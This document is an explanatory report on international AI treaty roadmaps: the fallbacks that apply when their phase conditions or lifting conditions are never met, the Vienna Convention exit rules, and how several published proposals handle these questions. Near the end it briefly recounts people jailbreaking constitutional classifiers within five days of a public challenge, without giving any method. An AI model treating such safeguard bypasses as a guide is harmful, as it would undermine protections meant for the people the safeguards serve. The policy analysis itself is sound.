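# What happens in international AI roadmaps when the conditions for the next phase are never met

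## What is a phase condition, and what can happen if it is never met?

International roadmaps for advanced AI are plans for states to take on duties to one another in steps. The duties concern the most capable AI systems, which developers create through training runs, very large calculations performed on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. People who write these plans worry that the systems could be misused, that humans could lose control of them, and that competition could lead states to neglect safety. Rival governments rarely trust one another enough to accept binding limits at the outset, so the plans tend to start with easier steps, such as regular talks, and add inspections and limits later. Some also describe how the limits would eventually be lifted.

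*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a plan of this kind for an international AI agency. The plan starts with first evaluations of frontier models, moves on to a network of national AI safety institutes, and then develops safeguards through a series of AI summits. Other plans set dates for their phases. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) summarises Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), pause frontier development in 2035, and restart it in 2040.

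The United States and China have reached the talking stage. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, and mentions a separate channel for AI-related incidents. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

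### An invented roadmap

A made-up treaty makes the vocabulary easier to keep straight. Two rival states sign up to three phases:

1. Dialogue. Officials meet twice a year to exchange views on AI risks.
2. Declarations. Each state declares its large data centres and gives notice of every large training run.
3. Verified limits. Neither state may allow a training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing power, and inspectors check.

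A *compute limit* is a ceiling on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system. Where to set it is disputed. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

A *phase condition* is the event, finding or decision that must occur before a roadmap moves from one phase to the next. The two states, for example, move to declarations once both governments approve a reporting form that excludes military and commercial secrets. They move to limits once a joint technical panel certifies that inspectors could detect a hidden training run above the ceiling. They raise the ceiling once the panel certifies that developers can control the systems they would train above it. The *default outcome*, or *fallback*, is what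 the parties must do, or are free to do, if a condition is not met.

Suppose the treaty gives the panel until 2030 to issue its certificate on detection and until 2035 to issue its certificate on control. If the treaty instead said only that limits begin "once" the panel certifies, with no deadline, the panel could keep working indefinitely and no one could ever say that the condition had failed.

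### Tightening and lifting

The 2030 certificate is a *tightening condition*, which brings in stricter duties. The 2035 certificate is a *lifting condition*, which relaxes or ends existing limits. Finke (2026) calls this kind of condition a "relaxation condition" in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Suppose the drafters wrote no fallback, and everyone stays in the current phase until someone meets the condition for the next one. If the panel cannot certify the inspectors' methods in 2030, the states go on filing declarations, and either may train a system of any size so long as it gives notice. This lax result is a *stall*, in which no limits exist yet and the current phase continues with no deadline and no new duty. Suppose instead that the panel certifies the methods on time and the limits take effect, but in 2035 it cannot certify that developers would keep control of larger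 systems. Then nobody may train above the ceiling. This strict result is a *holding default*, in which existing limits stay in force until the parties satisfy a lifting condition. Whether keeping the status quo is a safe fallback therefore depends on whether limits are already in force.

The government that benefits from delay also changes over time. A government that dislikes limits has a strong reason to find fault with the detection methods in 2030. If the limits take effect anyway, the same government will want the 2035 certificate to be granted on lenient terms, and its more cautious partner will benefit from further study.

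The wording of the condition also decides who has to prove what. Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development above a compute threshold if audits show unacceptable risk. If the auditors never find such a risk, development continues under oversight. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". An inconclusive audit would then stop a training run, which the proposed treaty would allow to proceed.

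### The defaults, one by one

A treaty can also prescribe a *lapse*, or *sunset*, in which duties end on a set date unless the parties renew them. If the invented treaty had this fallback, a missed certificate in 2030 would end the declarations, and one in 2035 would end the ceiling and the inspections. Drafters can instead write a partial lapse, which ends the ceiling but keeps the declarations.

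Under *automatic tightening*, by contrast, stricter rules take effect on a set date unless the parties agree otherwise. The ceiling would take effect in 2030 with or without the panel's certificate. The drawback is that inspectors could not fully check the limit for a while, so each of the two states would have to wonder whether the other was cheating. In 2035 the treaty might cut the ceiling by half.

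A *ratchet* is a rule that commitments may stay the same or become stricter but may not weaken. Just after a lifting condition is missed, a ratchet is hard to distinguish from a holding default, because the ceiling stays in place under both. If the panel later certifies that developers can control larger systems, the ceiling rises under a holding default, but a pure ratchet never allows it to rise.

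| Default | In force the day after the missed tightening condition (2030) | In force the day after the missed lifting condition (2035) |
|---|---|---|
| Stall (2030) or holding default (2035) | Declarations; no ceiling | Declarations, ceiling and inspections |
| Lapse | Nothing | Nothing |
| Automatic tightening | Declarations, ceiling and inspections | Declarations, a lower ceiling and inspections |
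| Ratchet | Declarations, which the parties may extend but not narrow; no ceiling | Declarations, inspections and a ceiling that may fall but not rise |

### What a phase condition is not

A phase condition applies among states that a treaty already binds. It is easily confused with other treaty clauses that begin with "if" or "once", such as the entry-into-force rule, which determines when a treaty first binds anyone. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make, interpret and end treaties, lets negotiators set this rule. If they don't, Article 24 brings the treaty into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Convention itself required thirty-five ratifications or accessions. Without the thirty-fifth, it would not have entered into force, and there would have been no fallback to apply.

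The distinction is less clear if drafters put each phase in a separate treaty. The condition for tightening limits is then that states negotiate and ratify a new treaty, and if they never do, they keep only the treaties they signed earlier.

Penalties for breach also differ from phase conditions, because a condition can go unmet while every party keeps its promises. Under Article 60 of the Convention, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A state that hides a data centre in Phase 2 could well be in material breach, but a panel that studies detection methods honestly and cannot certify them has breached nothing. A treaty with strong penalties may therefore still have no provision for a phase condition that is never met.

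### How a condition comes to fail

A lifting condition may never be met because it requires a scientific result that researchers never achieve. Finke outlines one that would require AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, but notes that many developers consider such systems unattainable.

In other cases, what the condition requires does happen, but nobody can verify it. Both states in the invented treaty might declare every data centre they own and still be unable to prove it to each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys the tools for verifying such claims and concludes that most of the specific mechanisms are not yet technologically mature. Lifting conditions have the same problem. Scholefield and her co-authors quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe,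 so the panel might be unable to show that a safe system is safe.

A party can also block the finding that a condition has been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty whose governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore refuse to relax a limit, however good the evidence for relaxing it.

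Finally, the drafters may never have specified what would satisfy the condition. Scholefield and her co-authors review a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that would prohibit development above a threshold of unacceptable risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". That phrase does not define "adequate", so two governments could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the condition had been met.

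These failures may look identical from outside, since in each case the date passes without a certificate, but they call for different remedies. A deadline with an unwelcome fallback can get a stalling government to act, but it does not help solve an open problem in computer science, and it may tempt a panel to certify that a condition has been met without knowing whether it has.

### The reversion point

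The *reversion point* is the situation the parties end up in if they agree on nothing, and each of them judges any offer against it. For example, a tenant whose lease rolls over at the old rent can turn down every increase the landlord proposes. The same tenant would accept a much higher rent for the same flat if the lease ended on Friday and they had nowhere else to live.

Before any AI treaty exists, the natural candidate for the reversion point is a race. In Gan's model of two countries deciding whether to pause, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where cooperation would be sustainable, so neither country gains by stopping alone. Once the countries have signed something, the reversion point for the next negotiation becomes the fallback of the phase they are in, and that fallback affects the talks well before it would apply. In the invented roadmap in 2029, a government content with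 declarations can reject every proposed ceiling at no loss if the fallback is a stall. Under automatic tightening, the same government will face a ceiling next year whether it negotiates or not, so it has a reason to propose one it can accept. Under a lapse, both governments will lose even the declarations, and the one that values them more is in the weaker position.

If chips accumulate while training is halted, a treaty that lapses after a long pause returns the parties to a faster race than the one they left. In Gan's calibration, installed computing power doubles every six months even if no one uses it to train more advanced AI, so there is sixteen times as much after a two-year pause. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Gan offers these figures as an illustration, and the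 effect would be smaller if chips accumulated more slowly.

### When the text is silent

If the drafters leave out a fallback, general treaty law provides a partial one. Article 42 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's rules. Those rules don't list a missed phase condition as grounds for either.

Under Article 54, parties may end a treaty, or one of them may leave it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all of them consent. Treaties usually provide for leaving through a *withdrawal clause*, which sets when a state may leave and how much notice it must give. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal or termination, Article 56 bars a party from leaving on its own unless the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing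 state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The invented treaty has no fallback, end date or withdrawal clause, so these articles determine what happens when a certificate is missed. After the missed certificate in 2030, the declarations still bind both states, but there is no ceiling. If a certificate is missed in 2035, the ceiling still binds them, and one state acting alone would struggle to get out. Drafters who say nothing about missed conditions therefore accept a lax result before the limits begin and a strict one afterwards, perhaps without meaning to.

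A state that wants to escape the ceiling might invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, but the article is narrow. The change must concern circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. An unmet lifting condition seems unlikely to qualify, since parties who wrote the condition presumably knew that it might fail. Finke thinks the more likely case is a state outside the treaty that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That seems right politically, but negotiators who had discussed the danger would have trouble calling it unforeseen.

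The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the others of its claim and its reasons, then wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If someone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and either side may start formal conciliation only after a further twelve months without one. On Gan's assumption about chips, computing power could grow more than fivefold in that time. If the treaty ends, Article 70 frees the parties from carrying it out further but preserves the rights and legal situations created by carrying it out earlier.

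All of this assumes that Phase 1 rests on a treaty. If it rests on a political understanding between two leaders, the Convention's rules on exit do not apply, and either government can simply stop sending its officials.

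## Do the published roadmaps from dialogue to binding limits name a fallback?

The published roadmaps do not name a fallback. Six proposals from 2024 and 2025 either describe a route from voluntary cooperation to binding limits on AI or set a date for an international agreement. Five of them do not specify what governments must or may do if the limits or the agreement never come, and neither does ControlAI's summary of the sixth, *A Narrow Path*. A few of the proposals contain rules for related problems, such as scientists who cannot agree on how dangerous a system is, but those rules apply only once a treaty is in force.

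### Routes from talks to limits

The longest route, with six stages, is in Appendix C of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. In Stage One the leaders of the United States and China issue a joint declaration, with a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start to track chips and research. In Stage Two they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems (each system's purpose, hardware and data centre locations) and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits first come up in Stage Three, when the two governments negotiate a ban on training above a compute threshold and test ways of checking what AI chips are doing. The agreement takes effect in Stage Four. Stage Five is for research on the obstacles to safe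 superintelligence, and in Stage Six the world applies the solutions.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a gentler roadmap in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The first three phases cover evaluations, a network of safety institutes and summits. Monitoring begins in Phase 4. The easiest check is whether companies have published the safety policies they promised. Later, cryptographic methods could confirm how much computing a data centre does without revealing its content. Phase 5 adds trial inspections of the largest data centres. None of the five phases caps training. To put pressure on states, members of a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that fails the agency's safeguards.

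Lawyers have another way to split a hard negotiation into steps, called a framework convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that states first sign a convention with shared aims, principles and a conference of the parties, then negotiate protocols containing specific duties one at a time. The paper lists nine possible protocols and gives priority to one on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems of negligible risk would need no common rules, and systems of manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until safety methods improved enough to bring the risk down.

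ControlAI, a campaign group, puts prohibition first in *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international bodies so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, does not undo those measures. Phase 2 is for developing the science of powerful AI that people can control. Because the roadmap starts with limits, it cannot stall in dialogue, but it can fail to start. ControlAI's summary names no fallback if governments decline Phase 0, or if a few countries adopt it while the others keep racing.

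Scholefield and colleagues propose a single treaty with no phases. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would regulate development above a compute threshold from the day it took effect. Its condition is part of those rules, which allow an audit finding to pause work on a particular model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed in September 2025, specifies even fewer mechanisms. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer may cross, and to have them operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

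### What each step waits for

Appendix C has stages but no conditions for moving from one to the next. The obvious condition for MIRI's ban would be a successful test of the verification methods. But Scher and colleagues put the test and the negotiation in the same stage, and they neither make the ban wait for a good result nor define one. Suppose the methods catch a hidden training run in seven trials out of ten. One government could call that good enough and the other could ask for another year of tests without either departing from the plan. The treaty's Executive Council could not settle the disagreement, since it presumably would not exist until Stage Four.

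Belfield states no condition for moving the agency from one phase to the next, but he does state one for a different institution in the same paper, a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would jointly train frontier models. The partners would begin with a pilot project and buy the next generation of chips only if it succeeded, so that they could build trust without committing everything at the start. They would face this decision every one to two years. Belfield does not define success or say what would happen to the cluster or the partnership if the pilot failed.

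Under the framework convention, each step waits for states to negotiate and sign a protocol. Nobody needs to certify anything, and any state can hold out by not signing. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt the safety protocol first. That lets them proceed without a single reluctant state, at least for a while, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think the protocol must eventually apply everywhere, because one country outside it could put all the others at risk. They do not say how long the core group should continue alone, or what it should do if the missing country is one of the two that lead in AI.

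The Conditional AI Safety Treaty goes furthest of these texts in naming who decides. AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, approve the intervals at which evaluators test a model during development, and judge whether its risk is acceptable. If they find the risk unacceptable, the states must ensure that development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for ending the pause, so the provisions are consistent with letting a developer resume after changing the model, after a fixed time, or only when the institutes issue a new finding.

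The treaty is also unclear about inconclusive audits. Such an audit would not trigger the pause, but the provision on audits expects the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and an inconclusive audit would not convince them. A drafter would have to choose between the two standards. The treaty also has no rule for institutes that disagree. When Scholefield and her co-authors wrote, China had no official national institute, only five bodies that together did similar work, so it was unclear whose finding would count there.

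Negotiators could choose a clearer trigger. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model which passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one which fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would therefore start with the evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts try to do the dangerous thing with and without AI, and work backwards to design the tests. If negotiators did this before signing, they would know afterwards whether their condition had been met. They would still need to specify what happens if nobody ever runs the trial.

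### Dates, and one that is about to pass

These texts rarely give calendar dates. Belfield dates only Phase 1, to 2025, and that date is more a forecast than a deadline because it refers to tests he expected the institutes to run anyway. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention and its first protocols "as soon as possible". ControlAI's measures are meant to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, starting whenever governments adopt Phase 0.

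Scher and colleagues give no dates, although their own argument implies that delay is harmful. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below recent practice. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used roughly four and five times that amount. But better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same computing power every year, so if Stage Two lasted five years, the same ceiling would permit stronger systems at the end than at the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and allow for a change in the threshold. They also warn that verification gets harder as AI hardware spreads. However, their roadmap sets no point at which too much time in Stage Two would oblige the parties to adopt a lower ceiling or try something else.

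Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who also favour a framework convention, recommend settling the verification rules and an international institution at the outset, and listing the likely protocols with a timeline for negotiating each. The CIGI paper lists protocols but gives no timeline, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most institutions to later protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. Putting more in the first treaty means less depends on a second one that may never come, but the first then takes longer to negotiate. Adding a timeline would have slowed the CIGI plan only slightly, though on its own it would only show when the talks were late.

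The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* shows that a deadline achieves little by itself. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking governments to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Both were still requests for an agreement, made a year after the first request and three months before the deadline.

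The UN General Assembly did not bring an agreement closer. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked countries to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. In what amounted to a reply, President Trump said from the same podium that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) was published on 24 November, so the year it refers to would end almost eleven months after the call's deadline of 31 December. An agreement with working enforcement by that deadline would now be very surprising.

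The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not set out what should follow a missed date. It is a petition, and its signatories cannot bind governments, but they could have announced what they would ask for next, for instance that willing countries go ahead without the rest. The closest thing to a follow-up is the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which AI Safety Connect issued in September with CeSIA and The Future Society. It refers to the previous year's call and urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. This request is more specific, and perhaps better, but nobody had agreed beforehand that it would be the next step.

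### Rules that come close

The CIGI paper contains one true default outcome, which applies when scientists cannot agree on the risk of a type of AI system. Cass-Beggs and his colleagues would have regulators collect the reasonable estimates and base their decision on the most conservative. Suppose three teams put the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from some system at one in a million, one in 50,000 and one in 500. The treaty's council has set the limit at one in 10,000, the figure the paper cites for severe core damage in a nuclear plant. The first two estimates are within the limit, but under this precautionary rule regulators would use the third, provided it is reasonable, and the developer would have to wait or come back with better evidence. Cass-Beggs and his colleagues expect the rule to motivate developers to improve the science of risk assessment.

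It is a sensible rule, and it shows that these authors can write a default when they see the need for one. But it covers only a deadlock among scientists under a protocol in force. If the governments that were supposed to write the protocol deadlock, the paper leaves the parties with the convention's aims and principles and whatever the ordinary law of treaties adds.

Belfield's chip restrictions are not a fallback either, because they depend on the Phase 3 summits having produced safeguards. A country that fails the agency's safeguards loses access to advanced chips until it complies, but if the summits never produce any, there is no standard to fail. Belfield expects the United States and its allies to keep strengthening their export controls whatever happens to the agency. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about one group of states. No treaty would oblige them to do it or give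 the countries subject to the controls any say.

The literature that Scholefield and colleagues review contains another possible fallback. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, as well as Huw Roberts and his co-authors, think treaties are out of reach for now. They would work through existing bodies, using declarations, voluntary codes and shared norms that might prepare the way for binding agreements later. They offer this programme as an alternative to the treaty plans, and none of those plans adopts it as a fallback, though a roadmap could aim for a treaty and turn to this programme if the negotiators miss their deadline.

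### Why authors leave it out

Several of the texts are explicitly tentative. Scher and colleagues call Appendix C "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", Belfield calls his phases a stylised path, and the CIGI recommendations are preliminary. A sketch can fairly omit some clauses, though this only partly excuses omitting a fallback. MIRI's report also contains a complete draft agreement, with articles on duration and withdrawal, but that detail concerns the period after the limits take effect.

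In the CIGI paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate their protocol under two opposite futures. In the first, AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, so most of the regulation is national. In the second, AI advances fast and nobody can reliably control it, so even the joint laboratory holds back from training the strongest models it could. Both scenarios assume the protocol is in force, so neither covers what happens if states do not sign. The researchers plan to stress-test their measures under difficult scenarios, and a failed negotiation would be a good one to start with.

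A better reason to omit a fallback is that a plan without one is easier to negotiate. A government that joins a dialogue knowing that limits will follow automatically has in effect agreed to the limits. Suppose it values the talks at 2 units and expects to lose 10 from the limits. If nothing follows a missed date, it gains 2 by joining. If a missed date triggers the limits, it will join only if it thinks the chance of their taking effect is below one in five. A government that wants limits because they would also bind its rival would be more willing to join if there were a fallback, but the plan has to attract the reluctant government. Belfield openly acknowledges the advantage of asking for little, writing that policymakers need not commit themselves to the agency or the chip treaty any time soon.

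This justifies leaving out a harsh fallback, but not every fallback. The parties could agree that, if they miss the date, their ministers will meet within two months and each government will publish its reasons for refusing the next step. No government would stay away from a dialogue over that. Leaving out a fallback results in a stall, which suits whoever is content with the present phase. Leaving the question open to keep the reluctant side in the talks therefore also gives that side the stronger position. That may be an acceptable drawback, but none of the six texts discusses it as one.

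Another condition is political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist for their agreement. They want the text to be ready when it does. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may first have to see the risk differently, perhaps only after AI has done some concrete harm. They therefore recommend that companies report incidents, but they do not make an incident the trigger for anything. Both groups seem to assume that governments with the will to act won't need a fallback, and that no clause can help with governments that lack it.

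That is unconvincing because a government can have enough political will for one phase and too little for the next. In the same month that his government agreed to the dialogue with China, President Trump told the General Assembly that he meant to encourage AI and "not rein it in". A default outcome matters when a government is willing to talk but not to accept limits. Political will can also fade, since a government that would have accepted a firm date in Stage One may have lost an election by Stage Three. Parties who want a commitment to survive such changes have to write it down while they still agree.

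As a further defence, Belfield argues that the next steps are reasonable on their own merits, so governments should take them whether or not anything comes of the later phases. On this view, a roadmap that stops halfway has still done some good. His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It began in 1957 with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not settle the model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s.

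The argument holds for the early steps, because better evaluations are useful even if no treaty ever cites them. But Belfield's own figures weaken it as a case for having no fallback. He estimates that developers trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that a run ten thousand times larger is possible by 2030. That growth would take eight years, whereas the IAEA took thirteen to get from its founding to its model inspection agreement. The comparison is rough, since institutions may move faster now and computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. But if safety depends on the later phases, a plan that can wait indefinitely for them needs to cover what governments do in the meantime.

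| Proposal | Phases | Condition for the next step | Who decides | Deadline | If the step is not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Appendix C | Six stages, from a joint declaration to safe superintelligence | None stated | The US and Chinese governments lead; no one has the task of declaring a stage complete | None | Silent |
| Belfield, International AI Agency | Five phases, from evaluations to trial inspections | None stated | No one named; safety institutes and governments do the work | 2025, for Phase 1 only | Silent |
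| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Framework convention, then separate protocols | States negotiate and sign each protocol | The signatory states | "As soon as possible" | Silent; a precautionary rule covers scientific disputes once a protocol is in force |
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI's summary) | Phase 0 (prohibition), Phase 1 (international institutions), Phase 2 (controllable AI) | For Phase 2, rogue superintelligence prevented and a stable international system in place | National governments adopt Phase 0; no one named for later steps | Phase 0 "immediately"; protection should last 20 years | Silent |
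| Scholefield and colleagues, Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None; one treaty | For a pause, a finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes make the finding and states enforce it | None | Silent on failure to agree the treaty and on how a pause ends |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | None; one agreement | Governments agree on red lines | Governments | End of 2026 | Silent |

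## How do proposals to limit AI handle limits whose lifting conditions are never met?

Proposals that start from limits already in force address failure more thoroughly than those that plan the route towards limits, but they differ on what should follow it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no fallback for its six stages, but its limits stay in force if the conditions for lifting them are never met. Finke's proposal would let its limits end after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue. The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that a deal could well collapse and aims to make the collapse less dangerous.

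### MIRI's draft: limits with no end date

Under Article XV of the draft, the agreement has unlimited duration, so its ban on training runs above 10^24 operations needs no renewal or periodic proof that the danger persists. Article III requires consensus between the United States and China on the Executive Council to raise the ceiling. Article XIV adds a review conference every three years. All parties may attend, but only the Council can amend the text, so a deadlocked conference leaves the limits in place. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

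The articles on duration and revision contain no conditions for lifting the limits, but Scher and colleagues suggest several in their commentary. Alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might need years of successes and a scientific consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The commentary also mentions strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project to develop AI under monitoring. It does not specify how many years of success would be enough, or who would decide that there was a consensus. In practice, lifting the limits requires both Washington and Beijing to agree, and a government that was behind might refuse just to gain time to catch up.

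The same consensus rule makes it hard to tighten the limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for five years, a training run at the ceiling could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. The draft restricts AI research to prevent this, but some research would probably continue in secret or outside the coalition, and the ceiling would then have to be lowered.

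In an emergency, the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, can lower the ceiling immediately. The lower ceiling expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either of the two member governments can veto it. The original ceiling, by contrast, stays in force by default. If the governments cannot agree on whether a new algorithm is dangerous, the older, looser limit therefore applies again on day 31. Drafters could reverse this by keeping the emergency ceiling until the Council agreed to remove it, though neither government may want to give an international official that much power.

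### When inspectors cannot tell

Article VII sets a stricter default when verification fails. If the Technical Body judges that its methods can't give enough assurance about how a set of chips is being used, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Article VI likewise requires factories to stop producing AI chips where monitoring is not feasible, until the Technical Body declares that it is.

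This could happen even if nobody cheats. The draft lets companies keep running existing AI models. With the algorithms of 2025, inspectors could tell this apart from training fairly easily, because training needs much faster connections between chips. An operator could install slow cables to show that a data centre wasn't being used for training. If researchers found a way to train over slow cables, inspectors would lose their best test, and data centres that had always complied would have to shut down until someone devised a new one.

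That would be very expensive, so governments have a reason to pay for better verification before they need it. They also have a reason to deny that verification has failed, and Article III may let them block such a finding. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and neither article exempts a finding that verification has failed. If the chips were American, the United States could perhaps veto the finding that would lead to their being switched off. This depends on whether an "assessment" counts as a "decision", which a final text ought to settle.

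### Leaving without the chips

A state may withdraw from MIRI's agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but withdrawal is not supposed to free it from the limits. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the other members make sure that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It has to hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every covered chip cluster, meaning any group of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this requirement covers every large data centre and many small ones. The departing state also remains exposed to what Article XII calls protective actions, which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes.

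The draft's weak point is that it relies on a withdrawing government to pack up its own chips. Scher and colleagues know this. They say these terms go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties, and point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They list stronger methods that the draft does not include, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and putting important data centres in third countries, where other parties could seize them.

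Critics often complain that a halt of this kind has no exit plan. Finke notes that authors have paid little attention to how limits would end, and that some people see the lack of agreement on this as an obstacle to any treaty. Their concern is understandable, because a government that gives up a valuable technology will want to know how long it must go without it.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk a lot and still not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they could shorten later. But they can shorten it only if both Council members agree. Scher and colleagues also concede that maintaining the halt for as long as necessary may not be practical. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building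 it themselves. The draft contains no special procedure for that decision. Leaders could reach consensus, withdraw on the terms above, or continue a halt they no longer trusted.

### Finke: five years to write the conditions

Finke considers a less favourable scenario in which China and the NATO members have signed, a few weaker states have not, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. The agreement therefore depends mainly on reputation. He looked at eight earlier treaty arrangements for a model of how to end limits and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. The arrangements mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

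The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was guaranteed to last about fourteen years, after which any party could end it with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan did so. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences had unlimited duration, but the United States left in 2002, saying it wanted to be free to defend against attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The Biological Weapons Convention also has unlimited duration and lets a state leave on three months' notice, but no state has left. Judging by these cases, a duration clause has little effect on how long a treaty lasts. None of the three treaties has a lifting condition that an AI treaty could copy.

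Finke therefore grades seven possible types of condition himself. The criterion he considers most important is accuracy, which is whether a condition tracks the real risk even when people try to manipulate it. The next is sovereignty, which is whether a state that changes its mind keeps a plausible way out. He also grades verifiability, which is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent, which is whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

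| Type of condition, as graded by Finke | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
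| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a few look generous. Finke writes that a lack of incidents under the limits may not show that development would be safe without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident, so a medium rating seems high for that condition. His text also rates the precedent for having no lifting condition as low, but the table lists it as medium.

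Progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type of lifting condition with high accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of constitutional classifiers, a defence meant to stop a model from producing harmful content. Paid testers attacked it for about 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first test as its lifting condition would have raised its limit, and the parties would have learned within a week that this was a mistake.

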